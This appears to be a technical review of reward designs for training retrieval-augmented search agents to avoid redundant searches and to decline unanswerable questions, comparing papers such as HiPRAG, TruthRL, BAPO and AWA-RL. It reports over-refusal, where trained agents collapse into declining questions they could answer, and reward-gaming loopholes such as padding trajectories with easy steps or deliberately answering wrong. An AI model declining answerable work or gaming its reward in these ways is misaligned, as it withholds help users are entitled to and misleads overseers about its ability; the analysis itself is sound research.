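HiPRAG identifies unnecessary searches within a trajectory. The agent has to write its reasoning as separate steps, each of which has a conclusion and may include a search. To check a search, Wu and colleagues give its query to the model as a question to answer from memory. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that answer equivalent to the step's conclusion, the search counts as redundant. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the reasoning and the conclusion, and an error counts as a failure to search.

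A correct answer in the right format earns 1 + 0.4g, where g is the share of steps that pass. With one redundant search in three steps, the reward is 1.27. Because g is a share, the penalty for a redundant search shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. It is 0.2 with two steps and 0.04 with ten, so an agent could reduce the penalty by adding easy steps that pass.

Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference string. By that measure, their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 67.2%, compared with 61.2% for the same training without the bonus. *R1-Searcher++* (2025), which adds a reward for relying less on the retriever, scored 62.1%. The share of redundant searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. The abstract compares the 2.3% with a rate of over 27% in earlier work, but the higher figure comes from a different checking procedure. Tang and colleagues used their own version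 of the check and counted 19.5% of HiPRAG's searches as redundant. Such rates are therefore comparable only within one paper.

The most useful result comes from applying the checks separately. These figures are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Steps checked | Accuracy | Redundant searches | Errors in steps without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
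| Steps without a search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Penalizing redundant searches alone made the agent slightly less accurate than using no check. Nearly all of the improvement came from penalizing mistakes in steps where the agent relied on memory. Even a penalty limited to redundant searches apparently discourages an agent from searching, unless the reward also penalizes unfounded answers.

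### Confidence as a sign of need

Calling two outside models for every trajectory is expensive. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tried a signal the agent already produces, the probability it assigns to each token of its search queries. When the agent searches, the paper's method, β-GRPO, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 only if every query token has a probability above 0.4. Otherwise the answer gets 0, the same as a wrong one. Correct answers without any search always get 1.

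Continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent in this way gave an average accuracy of 34.4%, compared with 30.9% after the same extra training on correctness alone. Redundant searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, while errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. An agent trained with this reward from the beginning failed to learn to search effectively.

The probability of a query's wording is an indirect measure of whether the agent needs the search. In the paper's example of a confident search, the agent copies almost the whole question into the query and gets a confidence of 0.99, but copied text is easy to predict whether or not the agent knows the answer.

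In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) instead use confidence in each step's conclusion. They have the model write several versions of the conclusion and measure how predictable the wording is. A curve fitted on 50,000 earlier cases converts this measure into an expected accuracy. A step without a search scores its expected accuracy minus a fixed reference level for the model. A search scores the change in expected accuracy due to the retrieved passages, so raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 scores 0.4, and leaving it at 0.9 scores nothing. They multiply the average score by 0.2 and add it to the reward, even if the final answer is wrong.

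Their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 69.3%, 2.1 points above HiPRAG's published score. It made 6.8% fewer searches than their reproduction of HiPRAG, with 20.9% fewer on single-hop questions and 6.6% more on multi-hop ones, as one would want from a selective reward. For a 3-billion-parameter agent, most of the gain from step scores depended on converting confidence to expected accuracy. The agent scored 65.9% with the conversion, 61.9% with raw confidence and 61.2% without any step scores.

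One weakness is that the method derives the curve from conclusions written without the passages from the current search, but also applies it to conclusions written with them. A passage that states a false answer makes that answer easy to predict too, and could earn the search a high score. In a check of 10,000 searches, larger estimated gains went with larger gains in accuracy on average, as judged by another model, but misleading passages could still be an exception.

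### Rewards that lead to more searching

All these methods try to remove unnecessary searches, but an agent can also stop too soon. Lin and colleagues list ReZero, a reward the agent receives for each retry. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces SARL, which encourages further searching less directly. The agent answers the question, then reviews its own trajectory in a separate context. It lists what the question requires, checks which parts the evidence settles, and judges whether the trajectory is complete. If it judges the trajectory incomplete, the program returns the review to the agent, which searches further and revises its answer.

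With m reviews, the reward is the score of the final answer times 0.8^(m − 1), plus half of an assessment score that depends on how the answer changed:

| Before the review → after it | Assessment score |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −2 |

Correcting a wrong first answer earns no more reward than keeping a right one, so the agent has no reason to start with a deliberate mistake. SARL penalizes repeated reviews but not searches. The agent therefore does better to gather evidence before its first answer, and at test time it does without the reviews.

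During training, the number of distinct queries rose to more than six per question. After training, SARL averaged 42.9% on ten question sets, against 34.5% for the best competing agent and 34.2% for Search-R1, all built on Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gains were on multi-hop questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, SARL scored 64.5% against 44.0% for Search-R1. On Natural Questions, where one search is often enough, it scored slightly below the best competitor.

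Whether an agent that searches more is better than one that searches less depends on the penalty per search. At SAAS's penalty of 0.05, two extra searches per question would outweigh SARL's 8.7-point advantage over Search-R1.

### Questions that neither memory nor search can answer

If neither the model nor the corpus has the answer, all eight attempts under SAAS will normally fail. SAAS then treats the question as undetermined and scores every attempt 0, so, as with OTC, the reward gives the agent no incentive to stop searching early or to decline. Extending the charge to undetermined questions would not help, because the charge applies only to correct answers.

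The other rewards don't solve this problem either. They all treat declining as a wrong answer, and some favour searching for an answer that isn't there.

| Method | Wrong or declined, no search | Wrong or declined, after searching |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 0 | 0 |
| β-GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| HiPRAG, correct format | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IKEA, correct format | 0 | 0.05 |

When every attempt at a question fails, the rewards differ only by the 0.05 that IKEA gives for searching. The group comparison then gives the attempts that searched a positive advantage and the others a negative one, so the agent learns to search on questions it gets wrong even with search. One search is enough to receive the 0.05, and further searches don't change it.

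The step scores of Sun, Wu and Mao distinguish between failed attempts, but not in a way that teaches the agent to stop, because useless searches reduce the average penalty for an unfounded conclusion. Suppose the reference level is 0.4 and the agent draws a conclusion from memory with an expected accuracy of 0.1. That step scores −0.3. If the agent adds two searches that leave its expected accuracy unchanged, each scores 0 and the average step score rises to −0.1.

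SARL comes closest to giving the agent what it needs to decline, because the review identifies what evidence is missing. But an agent that judges its trajectory "incomplete", even correctly, has to go back to searching. It can stop only when it judges the trajectory complete or reaches the turn limit, which Lee and colleagues set at 32.

SAAS already collects information that could support a reward for declining. BAPO, by Liu and colleagues, rewards "I don't know" when no attempt in the group is correct, which is one of the two cases that SAAS leaves undetermined. However, a group of failures is only weak evidence that the agent can't answer a question. If the agent has a 20% chance of finding the answer with search, four attempts will all fail 41% of the time.

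## Setting the reward for declining

The simplest way to make declining worthwhile is to set λ and a before training and keep them constant. Some agents trained this way declined a sensible share of questions, while others declined every question. In one case, the same values of λ and a led to both outcomes.

### Fixed values when the documents come with the question

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) set λ = 1 and a = 0, so a right answer earns 1, a decline 0 and a wrong answer −1. This puts the answering threshold at 0.5. They used group-relative training on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each. The model never writes a query. The program puts the retrieved documents into the prompt, and the model reasons about them before answering or replying "I don't know". For comparison, they trained another model that got −1 for declining as well as for wrong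 answers, which has the same effect as the correctness-only reward.

The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and declines for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

| Training | CRAG | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49%, 44%, 8% | 45%, 51%, 4% | 45%, 49%, 6% | 13%, 73%, 15% |
| Correctness only | 60%, 40%, 0% | 60%, 41%, 0% | 63%, 37%, 0% | 26%, 74%, 0% |
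| TruthRL | 57%, 19%, 24% | 54%, 25%, 21% | 52%, 15%, 33% | 15%, 16%, 69% |

The model learned to decline from CRAG alone, but it also declined questions from the other datasets. On HotpotQA, its share of right answers was 10.6 points lower than the correctness-only model's, and its share of wrong answers was 22.1 points lower. That is a net gain if a wrong answer is penalized as much as a right one is rewarded. On MuSiQue, slightly less than half of the answers it gave were right, so it would have scored slightly higher under its own reward by declining every question.

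Wei and colleagues also varied the decline credit on CRAG while keeping λ at 1. The ideal thresholds below follow from the formula (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

| Decline credit a | Ideal threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

A higher credit produced more declines, as expected, and even a credit of 0.5 did not cause a collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that a = 0 is best, but they compared the models using a score that also gives 0 for a decline. If a decline is worth 0.5 to the user, the model trained with a = 0.5 has the higher average payoff, 0.52 against 0.49.

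### The same values with a different result

Gul and colleagues used the same reward, with λ = 1 and a = 0, to train one of the models they compared with MASH. Within 25 training steps, that model was declining every question. Their experiment differed from TruthRL in several ways that could explain this.

The best-supported explanation is the difference in answer checkers. Gul and colleagues used exact match during training, while Wei and colleagues used a language model as judge in TruthRL. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule-based checker and changed nothing else, their model collapsed too. It answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and it declined the rest.

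A strict checker penalizes many correct answers, so the model learns to withhold them along with the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues scored the same untrained search agent on HotpotQA with two checkers. A language-model judge accepted 51.5% of its answers, and exact match accepted 19.5%. With λ = 1, always answering would earn an average of 0.03 under the judge and −0.61 under exact match.

The starting model may also matter. Gul and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter base model, which has had no training in following instructions, while Wei and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models. Size alone can't explain the difference, because TruthRL also worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which after training answered 38% of CRAG questions correctly, answered 16% incorrectly and declined 46%.

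Gul and colleagues' model also had to answer from memory, which makes errors more common. But TruthRL did not collapse even without documents. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 38.7% of CRAG questions correctly and 16.3% wrongly, although always answering would have lost points on average.

Wei and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their instruction-tuned models, so a warm start is evidently unnecessary when the model can already answer in the required form and sometimes declines. A base model may need a warm start to learn to do both. Nobody has varied the starting model or the warm start separately under this reward, so how much each contributed is unknown.

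### How a model gets stuck

An ideal agent would never decline a question that it usually gets right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can still produce a model that declines such questions.

Suppose the model attempts an answer with probability x and otherwise declines, with a = 0. Training does not change x directly. It changes an internal score v, which the model converts into a probability by x = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The reward pushes v with a force of

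x(1 − x) · [p − λ(1 − p)].

The expression in square brackets is the expected reward for answering, so the push is upwards if p is above the threshold and downwards if it is below. The usual penalty for drifting away from the reference model pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with a force of

x(1 − x) · β(v − v₀),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both forces contain the factor x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets hardly any signal to start again, and the penalty that should keep it close to its earlier behaviour fades at the same rate. In group-relative training, the reason is easy to see. If the model answers once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups of 16 contain nothing but declines, and such groups teach it nothing.

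The formula doesn't show that v can fall even on questions with a high p, because it leaves out how questions affect each other in training. Each question doesn't have its own separate v, since the network uses many of the same parameters to decide whether to answer any question. If the model gets most questions wrong, training on those questions also lowers v on the ones it could have answered correctly.

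Che and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, collapse occurs only when three conditions all hold: always answering loses points on average, the questions share a bounded internal signal, and the model chooses between answering and declining during training.

Che and colleagues also tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions and no search tool. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a decline. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model still knew the facts, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the low-accuracy training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three pairs of runs showed this difference, so the reward signal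 from hard questions had caused the model to decline easy ones.

A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. It stayed at a probability of about 0.0001 for some 6,000 steps and then recovered, but only on some questions. This was a single run, and few developers would train that long in the hope of a recovery.

The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward goes up. With λ = 1, a model that always answers and is right 30% of the time earns an average of −0.4 per question. As it declines more often, its average reward rises to 0, which looks like progress. A developer has to track the decline rate as well, and ideally test what the model gets right when it has to answer.

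Che and colleagues argue that TruthRL doesn't contradict their theory, partly because always answering may not lose points when the model has documents. That reason doesn't explain TruthRL's results without documents. Another possible explanation is that TruthRL's models reason at length before they decline, while the models in Che and colleagues' experiments decline or answer with their first token. Che and colleagues did not test declines that follow free reasoning, which is how a search agent declines.

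### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence r between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, it earns

w·y + 1 − (y − r)².

The last part, known as the Brier score, is highest on average when r equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer shows "I don't know" if r is below the answering threshold. The developer can then change λ without retraining.

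The weight w on correctness has to be above 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 would earn 1. A model could then increase its reward by deliberately answering hard questions wrong. With w = 2, the value Che and colleagues used, the first model earns 1.39 on average and the second still earns 1.

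With this reward, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%. For both models, a small trained component read the confidence from the model's internal state after the question, so the experiments do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

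A search agent would need a confidence estimate that takes the retrieved passages into account. Che and colleagues did not test one, and ready-made estimates seem poor. When Liu and colleagues withheld the 20% of an untrained agent's answers with the lowest token probabilities, precision rose from about 41% to 45.8%.

### Rewarding a decline only when every attempt fails

In Liu and colleagues' BAPO, the agent can decline during training but isn't always rewarded for it. The agent attempts each question eight times, with up to three searches per attempt. An answer earns its F1 overlap with the reference, and output in the wrong format earns −1. Each "I don't know" earns 0.5 if none of the eight attempts scores above 0, and nothing otherwise.

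Because F1 gives partial credit, a wrong answer can cancel the reward for declining. If one attempt at the fragrance question gives "Jackson, Mississippi" and the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", half the words match, so that attempt earns 0.5 and every decline in the group earns 0. The paper describes the overlap as character-level, but the program presumably compares words. If it compared characters, almost any wrong answer would cancel the reward, since most names have a letter in common.

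The credit depends on the agent's chance of success without anyone having to measure it. Suppose each attempt that answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, and ignore partial credit. If the other seven attempts all answer, a decline earns 0.5 only if all seven are wrong, so on average it earns

0.5(1 − p)^7.

Answering earns p on average. Answering and declining earn the same at about p = 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.5 that a fixed credit of 0.5 would set. But this threshold holds only while the other attempts answer. If fewer of them answer, it is less likely that one will be right and cancel the credit for declining.

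| Other attempts that answer | Average reward for declining | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5(1 − p)^7 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5(1 − p)^3 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Declining becomes more attractive as it becomes more common among an agent's attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of being right should answer if it answers in all its other attempts, and decline if it declines in all of them.

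To limit this, BAPO switches the credit off in two situations, one of which is early training. Until the validation score has gone about five steps without improving, declining earns nothing unless the decline rate drops below 5%. After that, the credit applies in full, and the program resamples a group up to twice if it contains neither a correct answer nor a decline.

The other situation is a group whose eight attempts produce four or more distinct answers. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent is still exploring, and they withhold the credit. This test is questionable because an agent that is guessing would also be expected to give conflicting answers, so the rule can withhold the credit on the questions where declining would be most appropriate. The rule also leaves an agent eligible for the credit if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

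### What BAPO's agents did

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 multi-hop questions without a warm start. They tested it on 200 questions from each of three familiar sets and on all 125 questions in Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions written by hand. Each cell shows accuracy and precision, as judged by a language model.

| Agent | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
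|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, may decline | 52.5%, 62.1% | 21.0%, 30.0% | 35.5%, 45.5% | 47.2%, 50.8% |
| Supervised training | 24.5%, 68.0% | 11.0%, 36.6% | 14.5%, 48.2% | 36.8%, 56.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.0%, 49.0% | 22.5%, 22.5% | 39.0%, 39.0% | 52.0%, 52.0% |
| ReSearch | 61.5%, 61.5% | 31.0%, 31.0% | 54.2%, 54.2% | 54.4%, 54.4% |
| Correctness only | 60.0%, 60.0% | 29.5%, 29.5% | 59.5%, 59.5% | 57.6%, 57.6% |
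| BAPO | 58.0%, 66.6% | 29.5%, 38.8% | 57.0%, 64.1% | 57.6%, 61.5% |

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the agent in the second row on its own correct answers, and on its own declines for questions where it had no correct answer. The agent became far too cautious.

The correctness-only agent is the fairest comparison because it had the same training data and settings. The percentages below are over all 725 questions.

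| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 370 | 355 | 0 |
| BAPO | 361 | 260 | 104 |

BAPO gave 95 fewer wrong answers but also nine fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. BAPO still answered 260 questions wrongly, so most of the errors remained.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether BAPO's agent declined the right questions. They gave the correctness-only agent five attempts at each question that BAPO's agent had declined, and it failed every attempt on 76.7% of them. It answered the rest correctly at least once, so an agent that started from the same model and used the same search tool could answer them, although it may have needed several attempts.

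In one printed example, the question is where the director of *Winds of the Pampas* was born. A larger agent, built on the 14-billion-parameter model and rewarded only for correctness, found no passage about the film but picked a director from the results and answered "Shanghai, China". The version trained with BAPO also found nothing about the film, and declined after its first search. It was right not to answer on that evidence, but it could have tried another query first.

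The experiments with parts of the method removed used the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Without the test for different answers | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Without that test or the delayed start | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Fixed credit of 0.5 for every decline | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

BAPO's delayed start helped accuracy more than its other safeguard, the test for different answers. That test added little, which is consistent with the doubts about it. With the fixed credit, the agent declined more than half of the questions and lost almost a third of its right answers, though it did not collapse completely.

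Delaying the credit carries the opposite risk, because an agent can stop declining altogether before the credit begins. When Liu and colleagues removed the 5% floor, so that early declines never earned anything, the final agent declined 0.0% of the questions. The later reward had no declines to reinforce. With the floor in place, the 14-billion-parameter agent's decline rate fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps and then rose to more than 25%.

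### A credit for each question

Zhang and colleagues use a different credit for each question. Their method, AWA-RL, starts with an agent trained without any credit for declining and measures its success rate p on each training question. A new agent then learns with λ = 0 and a decline credit of

a = 1 − p^γ.

Zhang and colleagues call γ, which lies between 0 and 1, the "courage" factor. A lower γ reduces the credit for declining, so the agent answers more often. They treat success rates below 0.05 as 0.05, so declining never earns the full credit of 1.

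| Earlier success rate p | Credit, γ = 1 | Credit, γ = 0.5 | Credit, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The agent earns 1 for each right answer, so its average reward for answering is p. If the new agent is as likely to be right as the old one, it should answer when p is greater than the credit for declining, 1 − p^γ. The break-even is p = 0.5 for γ = 1 and about 0.25 for γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues compare the credit with p^γ rather than p, which would put the break-even for γ = 0.2 too low, at 0.03.

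During training, the program also adjusts every credit according to how often the agent declines. The expected decline rate is μ = 1 − the average of p^γ over the batch. If the actual rate is higher than μ, the credit moves towards −1, and if it is lower, the credit moves towards 1. Suppose μ is 20% and a question has a credit of 0.24. If the agent declines 60% of the batch, which is halfway from 20% to 100%, the credit moves halfway to −1, to −0.38, and declining earns less than a wrong answer. If the agent declines 10%, which is halfway from 20% to 0%, the credit moves halfway to 1, to 0.62. The program averages the deviation over recent steps and rounds it to the nearest tenth to avoid reacting to random variation.

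This correction can stop an agent from declining more and more often, but it probably could not help once the agent always declines. When every attempt in a group declines, they all earn the same reward, so it makes no difference whether that reward is 0.24 or −0.9.

The credit for declining depends on the question's earlier success rate, not on what the agent found in the current attempt. Suppose that rate is 0.9 and the search returns nothing useful this time. With γ = 0.2, declining earns only 0.02 before the correction, so the agent does better to guess. On a question with a success rate of 0.05, it should answer only if it is at least 45% sure. Users would not want the confidence required to answer to vary like this between questions. The formula makes more sense as a way to keep the agent practising on questions it can learn to answer.

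### Unanswerable questions and fixed credits

Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler remedies, with and without a warm start. The first mixed unanswerable questions into the training set and kept the ordinary reward, presumably counting a decline as the right answer to those questions. The second gave every decline the same reward. Each cell shows accuracy and decline rate, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

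| Training | Without a warm start | With a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| No unanswerable questions | 47.2%, 0.5% | 54.4%, 0.2% |
| 10% unanswerable | 48.3%, 6.0% | 54.5%, 0.1% |
| 20% unanswerable | 42.5%, 29.3% | 55.1%, 0.4% |
| 30% unanswerable | 30.5%, 52.2% | 55.7%, 1.8% |
| Credit 0 | 49.3%, 1.7% | 55.2%, 1.2% |
| Credit 0.05 | 0.0%, 99.9% | not tested |
| Credit 0.1 | 0.0%, 99.9% | not tested |
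| Credit 0.2 | 0.0%, 92.1% | 48.8%, 23.9% |
| Credit 0.4 | not tested | 46.9%, 33.8% |
| Credit 0.6 | not tested | 43.8%, 42.1% |
| Credit 0.8 | not tested | 42.6%, 44.1% |

Without a warm start, training on unanswerable questions made the agent decline, but the rate was hard to control. Increasing these questions from 10% to 30% of the training set raised the rate of declining from 6% to 52%. With a warm start, the same questions had almost no effect. The warm-start examples were all successful answers, so the agent probably declined too rarely to learn that declining was sometimes rewarded.

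The fixed credits gave the most extreme result. Without a warm start, a credit of 0.05 for declining produced an agent that declined 99.9% of the questions, although an ideal agent would decline only when its chance of being right was below 5%. With a warm start, the agent declined 44% of the questions even when the credit was 0.8.

### What the adaptive credit achieved

The next table shows accuracy, precision and decline rate for AWA-RL on the same three sets.

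| γ | Without a warm start | With a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2%, 47.5%, 36.0% | 45.8%, 73.8%, 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.1%, 60.5%, 39.5% | 48.4%, 69.9%, 30.6% |
| 0.25 | 44.1%, 58.1%, 26.9% | 50.9%, 66.4%, 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 45.9%, 59.1%, 24.6% | 52.9%, 66.2%, 19.2% |
| 0.125 | 48.7%, 53.7%, 10.4% | 54.5%, 62.8%, 12.5% |
| 0 (no credit) | 49.3%, 50.0%, 1.7% | 55.2%, 55.9%, 1.2% |

No setting led to collapse, even without a warm start. With a warm start, the decline rate rose steadily as γ increased. At γ = 0.2 with a warm start, the agent answers 529 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 279 incorrectly and declines 192. Without a credit for declining, the figures are 552, 436 and 12. The agent therefore makes 157 fewer errors with the credit, but also gives 23 fewer right answers.

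The adaptive credit also improves on a fixed one, at least when the agent declines about a fifth of the questions. With γ = 0.25 and a warm start, the agent gives more right answers than with a fixed credit of 0.2 (50.9% against 48.8%) and slightly fewer wrong ones. The advantage is less clear when the agent declines more often. At γ = 1, its accuracy and decline rate lie between those for fixed credits of 0.4 and 0.6.

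The results for the individual sets raise doubts about how well the agent recognizes questions it can't answer. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three sets. Without a credit for declining, the warm-started agent answered 39.2% of its questions correctly, compared with 59.1% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. But at γ = 0.2, it declined only 13.7% of MuSiQue questions and 34.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. It still answered almost half of the MuSiQue questions wrongly, and its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by eight points. Perhaps missing evidence is easier to notice in 2WikiMultiHopQA's formulaic questions.

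The choice of training questions may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the agent always got right or always got wrong in a trial run, because under the usual reward every attempt at such a question scores the same, which leaves no difference to learn from. This also removed the questions most worth declining, which were those the agent always got wrong.

However, the agent can decline for good reasons. One long question required the total length of the highways in a city where a Ming emperor had received a guest. After several searches, the agent settled on Nanjing and found a figure for road density but none for total length. It considered an estimate of 210 miles, then replied "not enough information" and explained which figure was missing.

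### Why agents learn to decline before they learn to search

Declining takes a few words and always succeeds. An attempt to answer succeeds only if the agent writes a usable query, the query finds the right passage, the agent reads it correctly, and the answer satisfies the checker. If each step works 60% of the time, the agent is right on 13% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it is right on 66%. With a fixed credit of 0.2 for declining, declining earns more than searching early in training and less later. But an agent gets better at searching only by doing it, so one that switches to declining early never improves enough for searching to earn more.

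Expected reward alone can't explain a collapse into declining at a credit of 0.05 unless the agent was right on fewer than one attempt in 20. Comparing attempts within a group also encourages declining. In a group with no right answer, a decline gets a positive advantage, and because training divides by the group's standard deviation, a credit of 0.05 has as much effect there as one of 0.8. Declining then reinforces itself, because groups with no right answer become more common as more attempts decline. If all 16 attempts answer, 44% of groups have no right answer when each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and 3% do when each has a 20% chance. If 12 of the 16 decline, the figure at a 20% chance rises to 41%.

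Zhang and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the failure of that penalty cannot have caused the collapse they saw. The other half of the mechanism that Che and colleagues describe still applies, because an agent that rarely answers gets little training signal to answer more.

The remedies act on different parts of this process. Staging, as in BAPO, keeps the credit for declining low until the agent has learned to search, so that the reward for declining is compared with that of a skilled attempt instead of a clumsy one. This works only if the agent still declines occasionally when the credit increases. A warm start teaches the agent to search in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with the credit set at 0.2, the agent declined 92% of the questions without a warm start and 24% with one. A warm start doesn't teach the agent when to decline,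 and can make that harder to learn if its examples contain no declines.

An adaptive credit reduces the incentive to decline questions the agent can already answer, and the correction removes any incentive to decline if the agent does so too often. This was enough to prevent collapse without a warm start, but accuracy at γ = 0.2 was seven points lower than with one, so the reward changes and the warm start complement each other.

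TruthRL had less need for this because its documents were already in the prompt, so the model did not have to learn to search and could produce right answers from the first step. Its success with fixed reward values is weak evidence that the same values would suit an agent that still has to learn to search.

### Free searches

BAPO and AWA-RL both set c to 0, so declining earns the same whether the agent has searched thoroughly or not at all. An ideal agent would therefore use every search that had any chance of helping before it declined, up to the limit of three searches per attempt in BAPO and 20 turns with the search tool in AWA-RL.

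AWA-RL even directly rewards the results of searching. A language model scores how much of the necessary evidence the agent cites, and this score has a weight of 3 in the training signal, compared with 2 for the reward discussed above. Irrelevant citations count against the agent, but additional searches do not. The citation score encourages the agent to gather evidence before declining, so it may have helped prevent premature declines.

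Neither paper tests a penalty for searching. Such a penalty would make declining immediately more attractive, especially early in training. If the agent is right on 13% of its attempts and searches twice in each, a penalty of 0.05 per search lowers the average reward for trying from 0.13 to 0.03. A developer who wants both a search penalty and a reward for declining would probably have to delay both until the agent can search well, as SAAS does with its search penalty and BAPO does with its reward for declining.

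## Tying the reward to the evidence found

Most of the rewards described so far give a lucky guess after a failed search the same credit as an answer that a retrieved passage supports. In the *Bonanza* example, Search-R1 would have earned the full reward if Sam Peckinpah had been the right director. A developer who wants to reward only supported answers has to check what the agent's searches returned and, in some designs, what it could answer without searching.

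### Four labels in preference training

The earlier form of this idea used preference training instead of reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues sorted questions by whether the answer was in the model's memory, the retrieved passages, both or neither. They then used each question's label to build pairs of responses for Direct Preference Optimization.

| Where the answer is | Better response | Responses to avoid |
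|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | The correct answer | A wrong answer given after reading the passages, "I don't know" |
| Passages only | The correct answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages, "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers, and also the correct answer |

Sun and colleagues started from a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. That model never declined. After the preference training, it declined 65.0% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer, and its precision rose from 46.2% to 65.5%. It answered 63.7% of the other questions correctly, down from 70.2%. About 38% of its declines were on questions that its memory or the passages could answer.

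Accuracy was highest when the labels were based on both the passages and memory. The paper's measure, which also credits justified declines, was 64.1% with both, 58.9% with the passages alone and 45.8% with memory alone.

The mix of training examples affects how cautious the model becomes, much as the decline credit does in reinforcement learning. When questions from the last row made up 10% of the training pairs, the model declined 0.2% of such questions in the test. When they made up 70%, it declined 65.0%. At 90%, it declined about the same share (65.7%), but more than half of all its declines were now mistakes.

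### A reward for using the right source

In that experiment, the passages came with the question. A search agent's passages depend on its own queries, so the right label can differ between two attempts at the same question. In *Trust Within?*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore judge the passages during training, with a method they call Knowledge boundary Policy Optimization (KbPO).

KbPO measures what the model knows before training begins. The starting model, with its weights frozen, answers each question five times without searching. The question counts as known if at least three of the five answers are right. Stability, the average similarity between the five answers, doesn't affect this label but helps determine which questions are used for training. Selection favors known questions with consistent answers and unknown ones with scattered answers, which removes most of the unclear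 cases.

During training, a language model acts as judge. It scores the retrieved text from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as good. It also reads the agent's summary of its findings and classifies what the agent did with them. The agent earns an alignment reward of +α if its behaviour matches the one prescribed for the situation, and −α otherwise. That is the general formula, but the values in the paper's appendix are unequal:

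| Memory | Passages | Prescribed behaviour | Reward for following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Good | Combine memory and passages | +1 |
| Unknown | Good | Rely on the passages | +1 |
| Known | Poor | Rely on memory | +0.2 |
| Unknown | Poor | Decline | +0.5 |

The agent loses 0.5 for ignoring good passages and 1 for answering when neither source is reliable. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the balance between the last two rows, the 3-billion-parameter agent's error rate on TriviaQA fell from 94.9% to 64.0%.

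The agent also receives the F1 score of its answer. If the alignment reward counts in full, a correct answer based on good passages earns 2, a lucky guess with no reliable source earns 0, and declining there earns 0.5, so the agent should never guess, however likely it is to be right. However, the paper describes the alignment scores as process rewards, which it gives a weight of 0.2. With that weight, the three rewards are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and guessing earns more than declining on average when the chance of being right is above 30%.

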